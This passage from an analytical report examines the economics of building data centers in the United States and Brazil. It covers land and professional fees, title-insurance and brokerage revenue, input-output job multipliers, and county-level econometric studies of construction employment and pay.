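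| $1.4 million (price implied by Cushman & Wakefield's 7% average) | $840 million | 7% |
| $3.7 million (Prince William County) | $2.2 billion | 18% |

The last row probably overstates what a Virginia developer would spend on land, because expensive land encourages multi-story buildings on fewer acres. The land cost in that row also raises the total cost to about $14 billion, which would bring land's share down to about 16%.

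Fees are harder to estimate because brokers and lawyers rarely publish them. The next table uses an assumed commission of 2% on the cheap land and 1% on the expensive land, since commission rates usually fall as prices rise. It also uses assumed title insurance costs of 0.1% of the facility's value and assumed legal fees of $10 million for the rural site and $20 million for the Virginia site.

| Fee | Rural site | Northern Virginia site |
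|---|---|---|
| Broker's commission on the land | $1.4 million | $22 million |
| Title insurance | $12 million | $14 million |
| Lawyers | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | about $23 million | $56 million |

These fees come to 0.2% to 0.4% of the facility cost. If the firms bring in an average of $500,000 a year per employee, including support staff, the fees pay for about 50 to 110 job-years. That would add less than 1% to the low estimate of about 13,000 job-years for on-site construction.

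Leasing commissions could add more. Brokers usually price data-center leases by power capacity instead of floor area. If a developer leased the whole gigawatt to one tenant for 15 years at $100 per kilowatt a month, the rent would total $18 billion. A commission of 0.5% would be $90 million, more than all the fees in the table for the Virginia site. Two brokers with a small team could earn that commission. A technology company that builds for itself pays no leasing commission.

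### What the real-estate firms disclose

CBRE took in more than $700 million from data-center services in the second quarter of 2026, a little over 6% of its $11.2 billion total revenue (Davis 2026, *CBRE Reports Strong Q2 Amid Data Center Revenues, Office Leasing Gains*). Fortune's *How the AI data center boom has transformed the world's largest commercial* (2026) put the company's infrastructure-related revenue for 2025 at more than $3 billion, though that category may include more than data centers.

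The best figures for the other large firms come from *CRE Services* (Sheldon, McIlwee and Filek, 2025), in which analysts at the investment bank William Blair estimated how much each firm depended on data centers.

| Firm | Data centers' share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| CBRE | about 10%, up from 3% in 2021 | adjusted profit in 2024, before interest, tax and depreciation |
| JLL | low to middle single digits | revenue |
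| Cushman & Wakefield | about 3% | revenue |
| Colliers | 3% | brokerage revenue in its real-estate services business |

William Blair was seeking investment-banking work from all four firms and recommended their shares, so its analysts had reasons to present the opportunity favorably, which makes their small percentages more believable. But the percentages are probably out of date, because data-center construction spending has more than doubled since the year most of them describe.

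Probably only a small part of this revenue comes from land sales. Cushman & Wakefield reported closing data-center transactions worth more than $320 million in 2023. A commission of 1% to 2% on them would have been $3 million to $6 million, while 3% of the firm's revenue would be well over $200 million. The two figures don't cover exactly the same years, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

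Most of the rest pays for longer-lasting work. JLL manages more than 250 data centers, and CBRE manages 700 to 800 in over 50 countries. In 2024 CBRE bought Direct Line Global, whose more than 1,200 technicians install and maintain data-center equipment in the United States, Europe and Asia. Turner & Townsend, which CBRE controls, had about 150 data-center projects in progress in late 2025. The people doing this work have more in common with a site's permanent staff and supervisors than with land brokers.

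CBRE also profits from land through its development business, Trammell Crow, which buys sites that could suit data centers, often with partners, and sells them later. Sheldon and colleagues say these sales lifted profit in the fourth quarter of 2024 and helped make CBRE's data-center share of profit unusually large. The sales earn CBRE money from the rise in the land's price, as they would for any landowner, and from its work on zoning and site improvements.

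Brokers get little business from sales of finished data centers for now. These sales averaged $7 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, compared with $241 billion for office buildings. Sheldon and colleagues expect more sales once owners begin to sell the buildings now under construction.

### Title insurance

Data centers brought in about 10% of 2025 commercial premiums at First American, one of the two largest American title insurers, according to LSEG's *Q4 2025 First American Financial Corp Earnings Call* (2026). Seaton, the chief executive, first gave the figure as a share of all premiums, and the finance chief corrected him. If commercial revenue in the third quarter was similar to the second, it was roughly $1 billion for the year. Data centers would then have brought in about $100 million, or 1.3% of the company's total revenue of $7.5 billion.

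That $100 million can be used to check the 0.1% title-insurance cost assumed above. It is for a single insurer and equals 0.14% of the $72.5 billion of data-center starts that ConstructConnect recorded in 2025. The rate for the whole industry could be higher, although the $100 million also includes policies on refinancing and on sales of land where building had not yet started.

Data-center revenue was 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If data centers made up 10% of commercial revenue in early 2025, their quarterly revenue rose from about $18 million to $32 million, which is roughly a sixth of the total increase in commercial revenue of about $88 million. Revenue from energy projects grew 250%, and revenue rose in nine of the eleven property types the company tracks.

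Commercial title revenue has grown much faster than the number of transactions. First American (2026) reported commercial revenue of $314 million for the second quarter, up 34%, but the number of commercial orders it closed rose only from 15,300 to 15,700. Average revenue per order rose from $15,267 to $19,980. A policy on a $5 billion campus takes more work than one on a shopping center, but not in proportion to the higher premium.

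Much of the extra money seems to go to existing staff and shareholders instead of new employees. Personnel costs in the title business rose 9%, which the company attributed mainly to higher salaries and to bonuses linked to revenue and profit. The business also covers home sales, so this figure does not isolate the commercial offices.

Of every $100 First American's title business took in during the quarter, about $33 stayed with the independent agents who sell its policies, $28 went to its own staff, $16 to other operating costs and $2 to claims. About $16 was profit before tax, and taxes, interest and depreciation took the rest. Agents kept 80% of the premiums on the policies they sold. Many agents are small local firms, but Seaton said that customers with very large deals have to go to First American or its main competitor, Fidelity National. He has an interest in saying so, though few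 insurers can carry a policy worth billions.

### Lawyers

Data-center projects need land-use lawyers to seek zoning approval, real-estate lawyers to write options and leases, energy lawyers to negotiate with the utility, and finance lawyers to draft loan agreements. The financing work has probably grown fastest, since Mintz reports that raising money for these projects is increasingly complicated.

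Most American law firms are private partnerships that do not have to publish accounts, so there are no reliable figures for what they earn from data centers. Mintz, Polsinelli and many others advertise data-center practices, but these can be a few partners who also work on warehouses and offices.

At $800 an hour, the $10 million legal bill assumed for the rural campus pays for 12,500 hours, or about seven lawyers working for a year. Including their assistants and paralegals might double the number of people. Over the whole project, perhaps 30 or 40 lawyers would share the work.

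### Where the jobs are

No company or government agency publishes a count of the brokers, title staff or lawyers who work on data centers. One of the few published headcounts is for Direct Line's 1,200 technicians, who are not brokers and do not all work in the United States. CBRE has roughly 155,000 employees. If its data-center business had the same share of employees as of revenue, it would employ nearly 10,000 people worldwide, most of them technicians and managers in existing buildings.

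The best-paid work is mostly in large cities. CBRE is based in Dallas, JLL and Cushman & Wakefield in Chicago, Mintz in Boston and First American in Santa Ana, California. National teams can handle a purchase in rural Louisiana with a few visits.

A smaller part of the fees stays near the site. Developers usually hire a local land-use lawyer who knows the county board, and they need surveyors to mark the boundaries. The title insurer First American has about 800 offices in large and small counties, but its national commercial division handles many of the biggest deals. In a rural county, the landowners are likely to receive far more from the sale than all the local professionals combined. If local lawyers and surveyors earned $2 million on the 600-acre rural site, they would get about $1 for every $36 that went to the owners.

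## Multiplier models behind the largest job claims

The industry's trade association credits data centers with 5.5 million American jobs, though even the largest sites employ only thousands of construction workers. That figure comes from an input-output model, which traces a company's spending to its suppliers, to their suppliers, and to the businesses where all of these companies' workers spend their pay.

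Modelers sort jobs by how directly they depend on the original spending. Direct jobs are those on the project or in the industry under study. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as a transformer factory or a trucking firm. Induced jobs are at the restaurants, clinics and shops that serve the direct and indirect workers. The multiplier is the total number of jobs of all three kinds divided by the number of direct jobs.

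### A small example

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. It starts with a table of what each industry buys from the others. Real tables cover hundreds of industries, but the invented one below has three. Each column shows where each $1 of an industry's sales goes.

| For every $1 of sales | Construction | Materials | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys from materials firms | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.10 |
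| Buys from services firms | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Pays its workers | $0.35 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Profit, taxes and other | $0.15 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Jobs per $1 million of sales | 4 | 2.5 | 8 |

Suppose a developer signs a $100 million building contract and every supplier is local. The contractor employs 400 people for a year and buys $40 million of materials and $10 million of services. To fill those orders, the suppliers buy another $19 million of materials and services, and the round after that is worth $7 million. The rounds soon become too small to matter. If M is the total sales of materials firms and S the total sales of services firms, in millions of dollars, then:

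M = 40 + 0.3M + 0.1S

S = 10 + 0.1M + 0.2S

The solution is M = 60 and S = 20, in millions of dollars. At 2.5 jobs per $1 million in materials and 8 in services, that makes 150 materials jobs and 160 services jobs, or 310 indirect jobs.

Workers at the contractor and its suppliers together earn $55 million. If they spend half of it at local services firms, and the workers there also spend half of their pay locally, this spending creates 402 induced jobs. The total is then 1,112 jobs, a multiplier of 2.8. Without the induced jobs, the multiplier would be 1.8. Published studies use both versions.

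Few areas manufacture switchgear, so modelers must assume how much of the spending stays local. Only that assumption changes in the next table.

| Supplies bought locally | Pay spent locally | Direct jobs | Indirect jobs | Induced jobs | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 400 | 310 | 402 | 1,112 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 400 | 115 | 251 | 766 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 400 | 19 | 187 | 606 | 1.5 |
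| 10% | 10% | 400 | 19 | 31 | 450 | 1.1 |

The contract and the crew are the same in every row, but the number of extra jobs falls from 712 to 50. Halving the local share of supplies cuts indirect jobs by 63%, because more money leaves the area in every round of spending. The first row is closer to conditions in a large country, and the last is closer to those in a rural county with a traveling crew.

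### What three studies put into the model

The 5.5 million figure comes from *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, commissioned from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. For 2024, PwC counted about 1 million direct jobs, 2.8 million indirect and induced jobs from running data centers, and 1.7 million from capital spending, which includes servers as well as buildings.

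PwC's count of direct jobs excludes construction workers. It treats building a data center as a purchase from a supplier, so an electrician on a site counts as an indirect job. This helps explain the high multiplier of 5.5, because PwC includes jobs from capital spending in the total but not in the direct jobs it divides by. Without the jobs from capital spending, the multiplier is 3.8.

Only 3.7% of the indirect and induced jobs, or about 166,000, are in construction. These make up 3% of the 5.5 million and presumably include repairs and building work for suppliers. About 2.5 million of the jobs are in services, including health care and restaurants.

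The count of direct jobs also depends heavily on the definition. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) gave 603,900 direct jobs for 2023, and the 2026 edition gives 1,004,780 for the same year. The newer edition counts data-center services wherever firms provide them, including at companies the government classifies under other kinds of IT work.

PwC counts 47,870 direct data-center jobs in Virginia in 2023. JLARC, the legislature's auditor, estimated a little over 8,000 in fiscal year 2023, including contractors who work full-time at the sites. PwC counts every job in a federal industry category that covers data processing and web hosting. JLARC's consultants found that data centers accounted for only 15% of that category's jobs in Virginia in 2016. Most of the others were in work such as software development and document scanning.

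JLARC's own 2024 study is more useful for the building trades because it separates construction from operation. Economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center ran the model using the spending data-center companies reported to the state. The table gives their annual averages for fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

| Phase | Direct jobs | Indirect jobs | Induced jobs | Total | Multiplier |
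|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 35,110 | 9,945 | 13,992 | 59,047 | 1.7 |
| Operation | 4,373 | 6,615 | 3,830 | 14,817 | 3.4 |

Construction accounts for 80% of the roughly 74,000 jobs, so most of them depend on companies continuing to build. Operation has a higher multiplier but accounts for far fewer jobs. Its multiplier is higher partly because the economists counted only the data centers' own employees as direct jobs and treated on-site contractors as suppliers.

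About 28,000 of the direct construction-phase jobs were for construction workers, on roughly $4.2 billion of building work a year. That is about 6,600 jobs per $1 billion, six times the rough ratio from Abilene, partly because companies reported generators and cooling systems as equipment rather than building work.

JLARC's description of the sites allows a rough check on the model's figure of 28,000. Companies built at least 16 million square feet in 2022 and 2023, or about 32 buildings of 250,000 square feet each year. A building takes 12 to 18 months and has about 1,500 workers at its peak. If the average crew is half the peak, about 30,000 people would be at work at once. The model's figure is therefore plausible for Virginia in those years, but it would be a poor guide to a gigawatt campus full of factory-built equipment.

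People still cite the 2024 results. George Mason University (2026) repeated the split between construction and operation in a September brief, alongside JLARC's later estimate that Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers generates about 48 cents in other state revenue per dollar exempted. Jason El Koubi, who heads the state agency that administers the exemption, responded to that later review by citing the 74,000 jobs, according to Virginia Business. JLARC said the 2024 results are probably too low for more recent years because the industry has grown.

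Brazil's best-known estimate is much higher relative to the size of the project. *Brasil como Hub de Infraestrutura Digital* (2026), by FGV Projetos, calculates that one 100 MW AI data center generates about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs, not counting induced jobs. FGV Projetos is the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institution. Elzo Brito dos Santos Filho (2026) notes that the developer Scala Data Centers and a second company, Norgás, commissioned the study, and also cites its estimate of 1,860 permanent jobs. A Scala executive wrote the study's opening chapter.

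That is 126 jobs per megawatt, about ten times the on-site job-years per megawatt at Abilene. FGV Projetos also counts suppliers' workers, and the same money employs more people in Brazil because pay is much lower. Labor income in the study is about 47,000 reais per job, roughly a tenth of the $100,000 assumed earlier for a worker on an American site.

FGV Projetos modeled only the spending that stays in Brazil. The data center costs 25 billion reais, of which the customer spends 20 billion on computing equipment. The operator spends the other 5 billion, and only 3.6 billion of that stays in Brazil. If the economists had treated the whole 25 billion as Brazilian spending, the same ratio of jobs to spending would have produced about 87,000 jobs.

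### From jobs supported to jobs created

These totals equal the number of jobs a data center creates only if the workers would otherwise be idle, the suppliers are local, the project would not have come to the area anyway, and the workers spend their pay nearby.

Input-output models assume that a contractor who needs 400 workers can hire them without raising pay or drawing anyone from another job. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, calls this equivalent to assuming a perfectly elastic labor market, where an unlimited supply of people will work at the current wage. The assumption is most reasonable when there is little other building work and least reasonable for trades that take years to learn.

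Suppose the contractor in the small example takes a third of its workers from other local projects, and those projects shrink to match. The lost work would also have supported jobs through suppliers and spending, so in the row where half of supplies are bought locally, 766 gross jobs become about 511 net jobs. PwC acknowledges that its model leaves out price changes and supply constraints.

The assumption about local suppliers is easier to test, and careful modelers adjust for it. JLARC's economists left out land and counted all building work and 25% of equipment and software purchases as local. That 25% is worth about $3.7 billion a year, nearly as much as the building work, although JLARC says most equipment spending goes to out-of-state companies and no major server manufacturer is based in Virginia. The 25% appears to be a judgment rather than a measurement. Lowering it to 10% would remove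 about 4,200 of the 7,000 direct jobs the model attributes to making and installing IT equipment.

PwC's state figures add up to 4.15 million jobs supported by data centers in the same state. The other 1.34 million jobs in PwC's national total, nearly a quarter, are in a different state from the data center that supports them.

Whether a project would have come anyway matters most when a state is deciding on a tax break. JLARC says it is impossible to determine precisely how much the sales-tax exemption affects where companies build, though company representatives described it as a key consideration. JLARC's economists compared the industry's jobs with those the state could have supported by spending the exempted $573 million a year on public services. Subtracting those roughly 5,000 jobs lowers the industry's total from 74,000 to 69,000.

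This comparison is an easier test for the exemption than it looks. The state would have had $573 million to spend only if the companies had come and bought the same equipment without the exemption, and in that case the 74,000 jobs would have existed anyway. If the exemption instead attracted half of the industry, by the same model it would be responsible for about 37,000 jobs, minus some 2,600 that the state could have supported with tax from the other half, or about 34,000. If it attracted less than about 6% of the industry, the state would have had more jobs without it. The model cannot show what share the exemption attracted.

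Induced jobs depend on workers spending their pay nearby. Modelers generally use average household spending patterns, which fit local residents much better than traveling workers who live in RVs and send money home. In the small example, cutting the share of pay spent locally from 50% to 10% reduces induced jobs from 187 to 31. Even residents add less than modeled if they had jobs before, because they were already spending the wages from those jobs.

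The size of the payroll also affects the multiplier. The software's standard data-processing industry spends 24% of its output on employees and less than 1% on electricity. JLARC's economists changed these shares to 15% and 40% to match real data centers. The electricity change alone lowered the multiplier for operation by about 20%.

Modelers' general reply to these objections, that they measure gross activity, is fair. PwC states that its results are for activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created", and that the analysis does not assess policy outcomes. A gross count is useful for estimating how many suppliers a project needs or which industries would suffer if building stopped. But studies of different industries can count the same job. A transformer factory worker may appear in one study's total for data centers and another's for manufacturing. If studies gave every industry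 a multiplier of 2, their totals would add up to twice the number of jobs in the country.

This defense does not cover every claim. FGV Projetos describes the output and income in its results as additional to the Brazilian economy, which is a claim of net gains. A heading in JLARC's report reads that the industry "has added thousands of jobs". AGC begins its page on economic impact by saying that data centers create high-paying jobs, then lists the 74,000 for Virginia and nearly 9,700 construction jobs from a study of a single project in Ohio. A reader could easily take both numbers as net gains.

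Input-output models do not always produce large job estimates. Hicks praises a 2019 study of data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska, which estimated that a single data center would account for 154 jobs a year during construction and 37 a year in operation.

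## What comparisons between counties show

Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened in the same place without a data center by comparing American counties that got data centers with counties that did not. Input-output models do not estimate this. Four teams have published estimates since 2025, and two have already revised theirs. For construction employment, one team finds no net gain, another finds a rise of 11%, and a third finds much larger gains in the years to 2010 that had mostly faded by 2015. Estimates for pay range from no change to a rise of 5%.

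### Host counties were already growing faster

Comparing job growth in counties with and without data centers is misleading because developers choose their sites. They look for high-voltage lines, long-distance fiber-optic cable, land with a realistic chance of a permit and, for some cooling systems, plenty of water. Counties that have all of these tend to be bigger and more prosperous than the rest.

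Bahar and Wright, economists at the Center for Global Development and the University of California, Merced, measured this head start in counties that got their first large data center in 2008 or later. Between 2003 and 2007, private employment in those counties grew 13.6%, compared with 7.8% in counties that never got one. Average weekly wages were $748 in the first group and $576 in the second. The large data centers cannot have caused either gap because they had not arrived yet.

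When Bahar and Wright ignored the faster growth, private employment appeared to rise 14.6% after a data center opened, and construction employment 18.4%. When they allowed for it, the estimates fell to 4.2% and 10.9%. In an article for policymakers, they warned that naive comparisons, including some in industry-sponsored reports, overstate the effect on jobs by a factor of three. In their own estimates, ignoring the faster growth overstated the effect on construction jobs by less than a factor of two.

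### Difference-in-differences

The most common method compares changes in employment instead of levels. Suppose a host county has 1,000 construction workers before a data center arrives and 1,300 afterwards, while a similar county without one goes from 1,000 to 1,100. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second county's gain of 100 from the host's gain of 300 and attributes the remaining 200 workers to the data center. That estimate is correct only if the two counties would have grown equally without the data center, an assumption called parallel trends. If the host was booming and would have gained 200 workers anyway, the data center added only 100.

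Hicks applied the method to Texas, which publishes a register of the data centers that receive its tax breaks. He combined the register with quarterly federal job counts for the state's 254 counties through 2024 and tested the parallel-trends assumption separately for each industry. The assumption held in nonresidential building construction, where each new data center brought about 195 more jobs. That is close to the 154 a year that the 2019 input-output study of Sarpy County estimated for one data center under construction.

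The assumption failed in construction as a whole, in house building and in utility work. Hicks therefore set those estimates aside and ran an event study, which tracks employment from eight quarters before an opening to eight quarters after. It showed no statistically significant net gain. Hicks points out that the same concrete crew can work on houses, utility lines and a data center within one quarter. That would mean the 195 jobs are a gross figure, offset by similar losses in other kinds of building. Hicks (2025) wrote in a newspaper column that data centers have "almost no local economic effects".

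That conclusion is stronger than the construction evidence supports. In a county with 50,000 construction workers, 195 jobs are 0.4% of the workforce, and normal seasonal swings are much larger. An event study could easily miss a gain of that size even if every job were new. Hicks's results are compatible with both complete displacement and very little displacement.

Yue and Zeng, two researchers at Georgia Tech, applied a similar design to the whole country in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. They compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment was 0.9% higher on average in the first three years and about 3.5% higher in the longer term. Over the same periods, wages were 1.1% and then 5% higher, and the number of business establishments was 1% and then 4.7% higher.

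These gains are surprisingly large relative to the number of people a data center employs. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5% gain is 3,500 jobs. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that the permanent staff is often fewer than 100 people, which would mean at least 35 extra jobs for each permanent one. By comparison, JLARC's multiplier for running data centers in Virginia was 3.4. Later data centers account for some of the difference, since Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years of the first. The rest could be growth that would have happened anyway in these counties but not in the comparison counties.

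Yue and Zeng's published summary gives no figure for construction jobs, but building permits rose 16.1%. Georgia Tech attributes this to work on the new facilities. But the Census Bureau's county permit figures cover only new housing. If Yue and Zeng used those figures, the increase would mean more home building, which doesn't fit the idea that data centers draw crews away from houses.

### Synthetic control

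Sometimes no single county is a good match for the host. Suppose construction employment in the host grew 3% a year before its data center opened, while it grew 2% in one other county and 4% in another. Neither county matches the host, but an equal blend of the two grew 3%. In the synthetic control method, economists build such a blend for each host county, weighting the other counties so that the blend's past matches the host's as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the difference between the host and its blend after the data center opens.

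Bahar and Wright used this method in the May 2026 version of their paper. They dated the openings of about 770 data centers and found 93 counties that got their first large one (more than 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. They built the blends from about 3,000 counties that never had one. Six years after the first opening, construction employment was 10.9% higher in the host counties than in their blends, or about 700 more jobs in the median host county. Average weekly wages across all private industries were 2.8% higher.

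It is strange that construction employment kept rising for six years after a data center opened. Bahar and Wright attribute this to companies building campuses in phases, and about half of the host counties got more than one large data center. But counties with only one had an even larger construction gain, of 13%. Offices, houses and roads built after the data center may explain part of the increase, and so may growth that the blends failed to match. Between 2003 and 2007, the host counties grew 13.6% and their blends grew 10.3%.

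The construction estimate is also sensitive to the method. Bahar and Wright's estimated gain fell from 10.3% to 7.7% when they compared host counties only with counties that had a high-voltage substation and so could plausibly have hosted a data center. Both figures cover the 47 host counties they could match with and without this restriction. A version of difference-in-differences designed for openings in different years gave 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

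The most useful test of displacement groups counties into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. If a data center draws electricians from another county in the zone, employment rises in the host county but not in the zone as a whole. Total employment in the host zones was 1.7% higher after six years, which Bahar and Wright take as evidence of net job creation. Construction employment was only 0.3% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

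Bahar and Wright attribute the small construction figure to building work being concentrated at the site. But new construction jobs at the site would still add to the zone's total. The average host zone had roughly 44,500 construction workers before the data centers came, so 700 extra jobs would raise the total by 1.6%. A result near zero would make sense if most of the extra workers came from other projects in the same zone. The margin of error may be wide enough to include 1.6%, so the result is only a hint that workers moved between projects, though it agrees with Hicks's finding for Texas.

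Bahar and Wright also ran a placebo test, assigning invented opening dates to 300 counties that had no large data center. After six years, 63% of these counties had a gap in total employment at least as big as the average gap in the real host counties. The test is hard to pass because single counties vary far more than an average over 90 of them. They call it inconclusive and rely on the average. Some host counties clearly gained and others did not, so the 4.2% and 10.9% are poor predictions for any particular county.

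They also found no significant effect on population and inferred that residents and commuters took most of the new jobs. Traveling workers complicate this inference because they can add to a county's job count without adding to its official population.

### Canceled projects as controls

A county where a developer announced a data center and then dropped it may be a better comparison than any blend of counties. It had the power, land and fiber that attracted the developer, and probably the same economic prospects as a county where one was built. If the two counties were otherwise alike, the data center would account for any later difference between them.

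Bahar and Wright adopted this approach when they revised their work for Brookings. They enlarged the sample to about 1,500 facilities and compared labor markets where a data center opened with those where 52 projects were canceled. Over the first decade of operation, employment was 56% higher in data processing and 43% higher in telecommunications. In a typical host county, these increases come to 100 to 200 jobs. Wages were unchanged.

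The estimate of jobs fell sharply, partly because the two versions counted different jobs. The May figure of about 4,400 extra jobs in the median county covered all private industries. The new estimate is more comparable to the 500 jobs that the May version found in the information sector, which includes data processing and telecommunications, and it is less than half that number.

The revised brief has no estimate for construction employment, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the 11% gain. Bahar and Wright still write that colocation sites generate construction activity. The clearest reversal is in wages. Pay did not rise faster in places with a data center than in places that nearly got one, so the 2.8% wage gain in the May version probably reflected the kind of county that attracts developers.

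The estimates for telecommunications employment also changed. *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), a technical note from the same month as the May paper, found that it was up 46% in counties with hyperscale sites and 36% in counties with only colocation sites. In the revision, telecommunications employment rose only in hyperscale counties. Estimates for narrow industries seem to depend heavily on the comparison group.

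Comparing built sites with canceled ones also has a weakness, because developers do not cancel at random. The comparison will overstate the benefits of building if developers cancel where the utility cannot deliver power or the local economy is declining, and understate them if they cancel where prosperous residents organize against the project. With 52 cancellations, a few unusual places could also move the average.

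### Shift-share instruments

Another approach uses only the part of data-center growth that is unrelated to a county's recent economic performance. To isolate it, economists need an instrument, something that affects how many data centers a county gets but doesn't affect its jobs in any other way. A shift-share instrument multiplies a fixed feature of the county (the share) by a change that happens elsewhere (the shift). For example, when worldwide demand for data centers rises, a county beside a major fiber-optic junction should get more of them than one 200 miles away, regardless of local economic conditions.

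Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used two such features, the distance to the nearest long-distance fiber junction and the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They multiplied these by the growth of data-center revenue in China and in the rest of the world outside the United States. They measured changes in about 3,130 counties from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. They argue that estimates of a data center's effect based on first openings, such as Yue and Zeng's, can include the effects of a county's existing advantages.

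Alvarez and colleagues estimate how employment changes with a one-unit rise in the logarithm of a county's cumulative data-center revenue, or about a 2.7-fold increase in that revenue. For each such increase, employment in building construction was 82% higher by 2005 and 60% higher by 2010, but only 5% higher by 2015 and 7% higher by 2020. They interpret this as a burst of local work during the building phase that then fades.

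The early figures are implausibly large for an effect of data centers alone. Counties that had a data center in 2005 had gained more than two and a half units on average. At 82% per unit, they would have had about five times as much building employment as they would have had otherwise. Home builders may explain part of this, because the industry category includes them. The years to 2005 were a housing boom, and the instrument favors well-connected counties with many graduates, where demand for homes may have grown anyway.

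Problems in the employment data may also affect these comparisons. In the average county, measured building employment fell by about three-quarters between 1995 and 2020, though no such drop occurred nationally. Federal statisticians changed their industry codes during the period, and small counties with zeros in the data can pull such an average down sharply. Alvarez and colleagues describe their single-industry series as approximate.

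Comparing counties only with others in the same state removes the influence of state tax breaks, state economies and anything else that a state's counties share. In this comparison, the 2020 construction gain fell from 7% to 0.3% and was no longer statistically significant. The gain in total employment shrank from 3.9% to 2.6% and also lost significance. This check covered only 2020, so the gains in 2005 and 2010 might also shrink within states.

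In a later revision, Alvarez and colleagues use a new instrument. It combines terrain that made long fiber routes cheap to build with the points where a building can connect to those routes, and multiplies both by the growth of large facilities outside the United States. They report that this instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before the data-center boom, which suggests that it isn't picking up older differences. The abstract reports positive effects on construction employment and payroll, with the construction effect again stronger at short horizons. The near-zero construction result for 2020 may therefore not hold in the revision, but the broad pattern of an early gain that fades does.

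### Why the construction results disagree

| Study | Places and years | Comparison | Construction employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Texas counties to 2024 | Difference-in-differences | +195 nonresidential building jobs per data center; no significant gain across construction | no estimate |
| Bahar and Wright, May version | 93 host counties, 2003–2024 | Synthetic control | +11% after six years | +3% |
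| Brookings revision | about 1,500 facilities, 2003–2024 | 52 canceled projects | no estimate | unchanged |
| Yue and Zeng | counties with a first data center | Difference-in-differences | no estimate; building permits +16% | +5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | about 3,130 counties, 1995–2020 | Shift-share instruments | large gains by 2005 and 2010; near zero by 2020 within states | total wages up |

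The estimates differ partly because they use different units. Hicks estimates jobs per data center, while Bahar and Wright estimate the effect of everything that follows a county's first one. The host counties in Bahar and Wright's study had a median of two large data centers and a mean of 4.9, so their estimate of 700 construction jobs works out to between about 140 and 350 per data center. Hicks's estimate of 195 is within that range.

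Researchers often date a data center's effect on jobs from its opening, when most of the building work is finished. In the two-year example used earlier, an average of 1,100 people work on the site. If the county normally has 2,000 construction workers, it has 3,100 in the year before the opening and 2,000 in the year after. An economist who treats the year before as normal would record a loss of 1,100 jobs, although the project provided 2,200 job-years.

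Bahar and Wright date most openings from the day a volunteer first drew the building on OpenStreetMap, a free online map, which is usually within two years of completion. When they moved the date back three years and looked only at the period before the real opening, they found no significant gain in total employment, though crews should have been on site for much of that time. The crews may have been too small to show up in a large county, or their employers may have reported them elsewhere. Hicks uses the date a company applied for its tax break, which he considers a good proxy for initial construction and deployment, so his 195 jobs are more likely to include the building phase.

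For recent years, Alvarez and colleagues use industry code 236, which covers firms that put up whole buildings, including home builders. Electrical, plumbing and cooling contractors have a separate code, 238, so the measure leaves out electricians pulling cable in a data center. Hicks's figure of 195 jobs excludes house building, but it also excludes electrical contractors. Only the May version from Bahar and Wright gives an estimate for the whole construction sector.

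Bahar and Wright exclude counties that had large data centers before 2008, which removes Northern Virginia, Silicon Valley and most other established hubs. Their results apply to counties new to the industry, not to the places where data-center builders have competed longest for electricians. Loudoun and Prince William counties in Virginia contain about 19% of the country's mapped data centers, according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026).

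The buildings in these studies are also much smaller than the newest campuses. Bahar and Wright say a typical hyperscale campus costs $500 million to $2 billion and draws 100 to 500 MW. Hyperion's 7,000 construction workers in Richland Parish are ten times the gain they found in the median host county. The employment data in the most recent studies stop at the end of 2024, and crews began clearing land at Abilene only in May of that year. The data in the first version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper stop in 2020, before the AI boom began.

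### Pay

The wage estimates are averages over all private industries in a county, or over everyone who files a tax return there. They can rise because electricians earn more, or because a county gains a few hundred well-paid technicians. Bahar and Wright tried to separate these two causes in their May version. Workers who stayed in their jobs earned 3.3% more than in the blended counties, and new hires earned 3.8% more, so a change in the mix of workers doesn't fully explain the higher wages. With canceled projects as the comparison, the average gain disappeared.

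Yue and Zeng's 5% is the highest estimate, but their comparison counties, though similar to the hosts, were not places that a developer had already picked. If the wage gain in Bahar and Wright's May version mostly reflected the type of county, at least part of the 5% could reflect it too.

Alvarez and colleagues report that total wages on a county's tax returns were 5.9% higher in 2020 for each unit of data-center growth. The number of returns was also 5.9% higher, so average wages per return hardly changed.

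None of the four studies measures electricians' or pipefitters' pay separately, so their results cannot confirm or rule out the site premium. An electrician could earn 30% more on a data center without noticeably changing average pay in a county of 100,000 workers. But the best current evidence, the comparison with canceled projects, makes large general pay rises in host counties look unlikely.

### Metropolitan and rural counties

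Yue and Zeng found that almost all of the benefit went to metropolitan counties, where employment rose about 4.1% and wages 5.5%. In less populous counties the effects on jobs and pay were negligible, apart from a small fall in unemployment. Their explanation is that metropolitan areas already have contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers, while rural counties have to bring them in and most of the spending leaves the county with them. This fits Richland Parish, where the peak crew outnumbers the whole region's construction workforce.

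Bahar and Wright's May version shows the opposite, with total employment rising 5.6% in rural host counties and 3.3% in urban ones. The results probably conflict mainly because of how rural is defined. Bahar and Wright count a host county as rural if its employment is below the median for host counties, which was around 100,000 private-sector jobs. A county with 60,000 jobs on the edge of a city would be rural by their definition and metropolitan by many others. Yue and Zeng's result is the better guide to a place like Richland Parish, which has only 20,000 residents.

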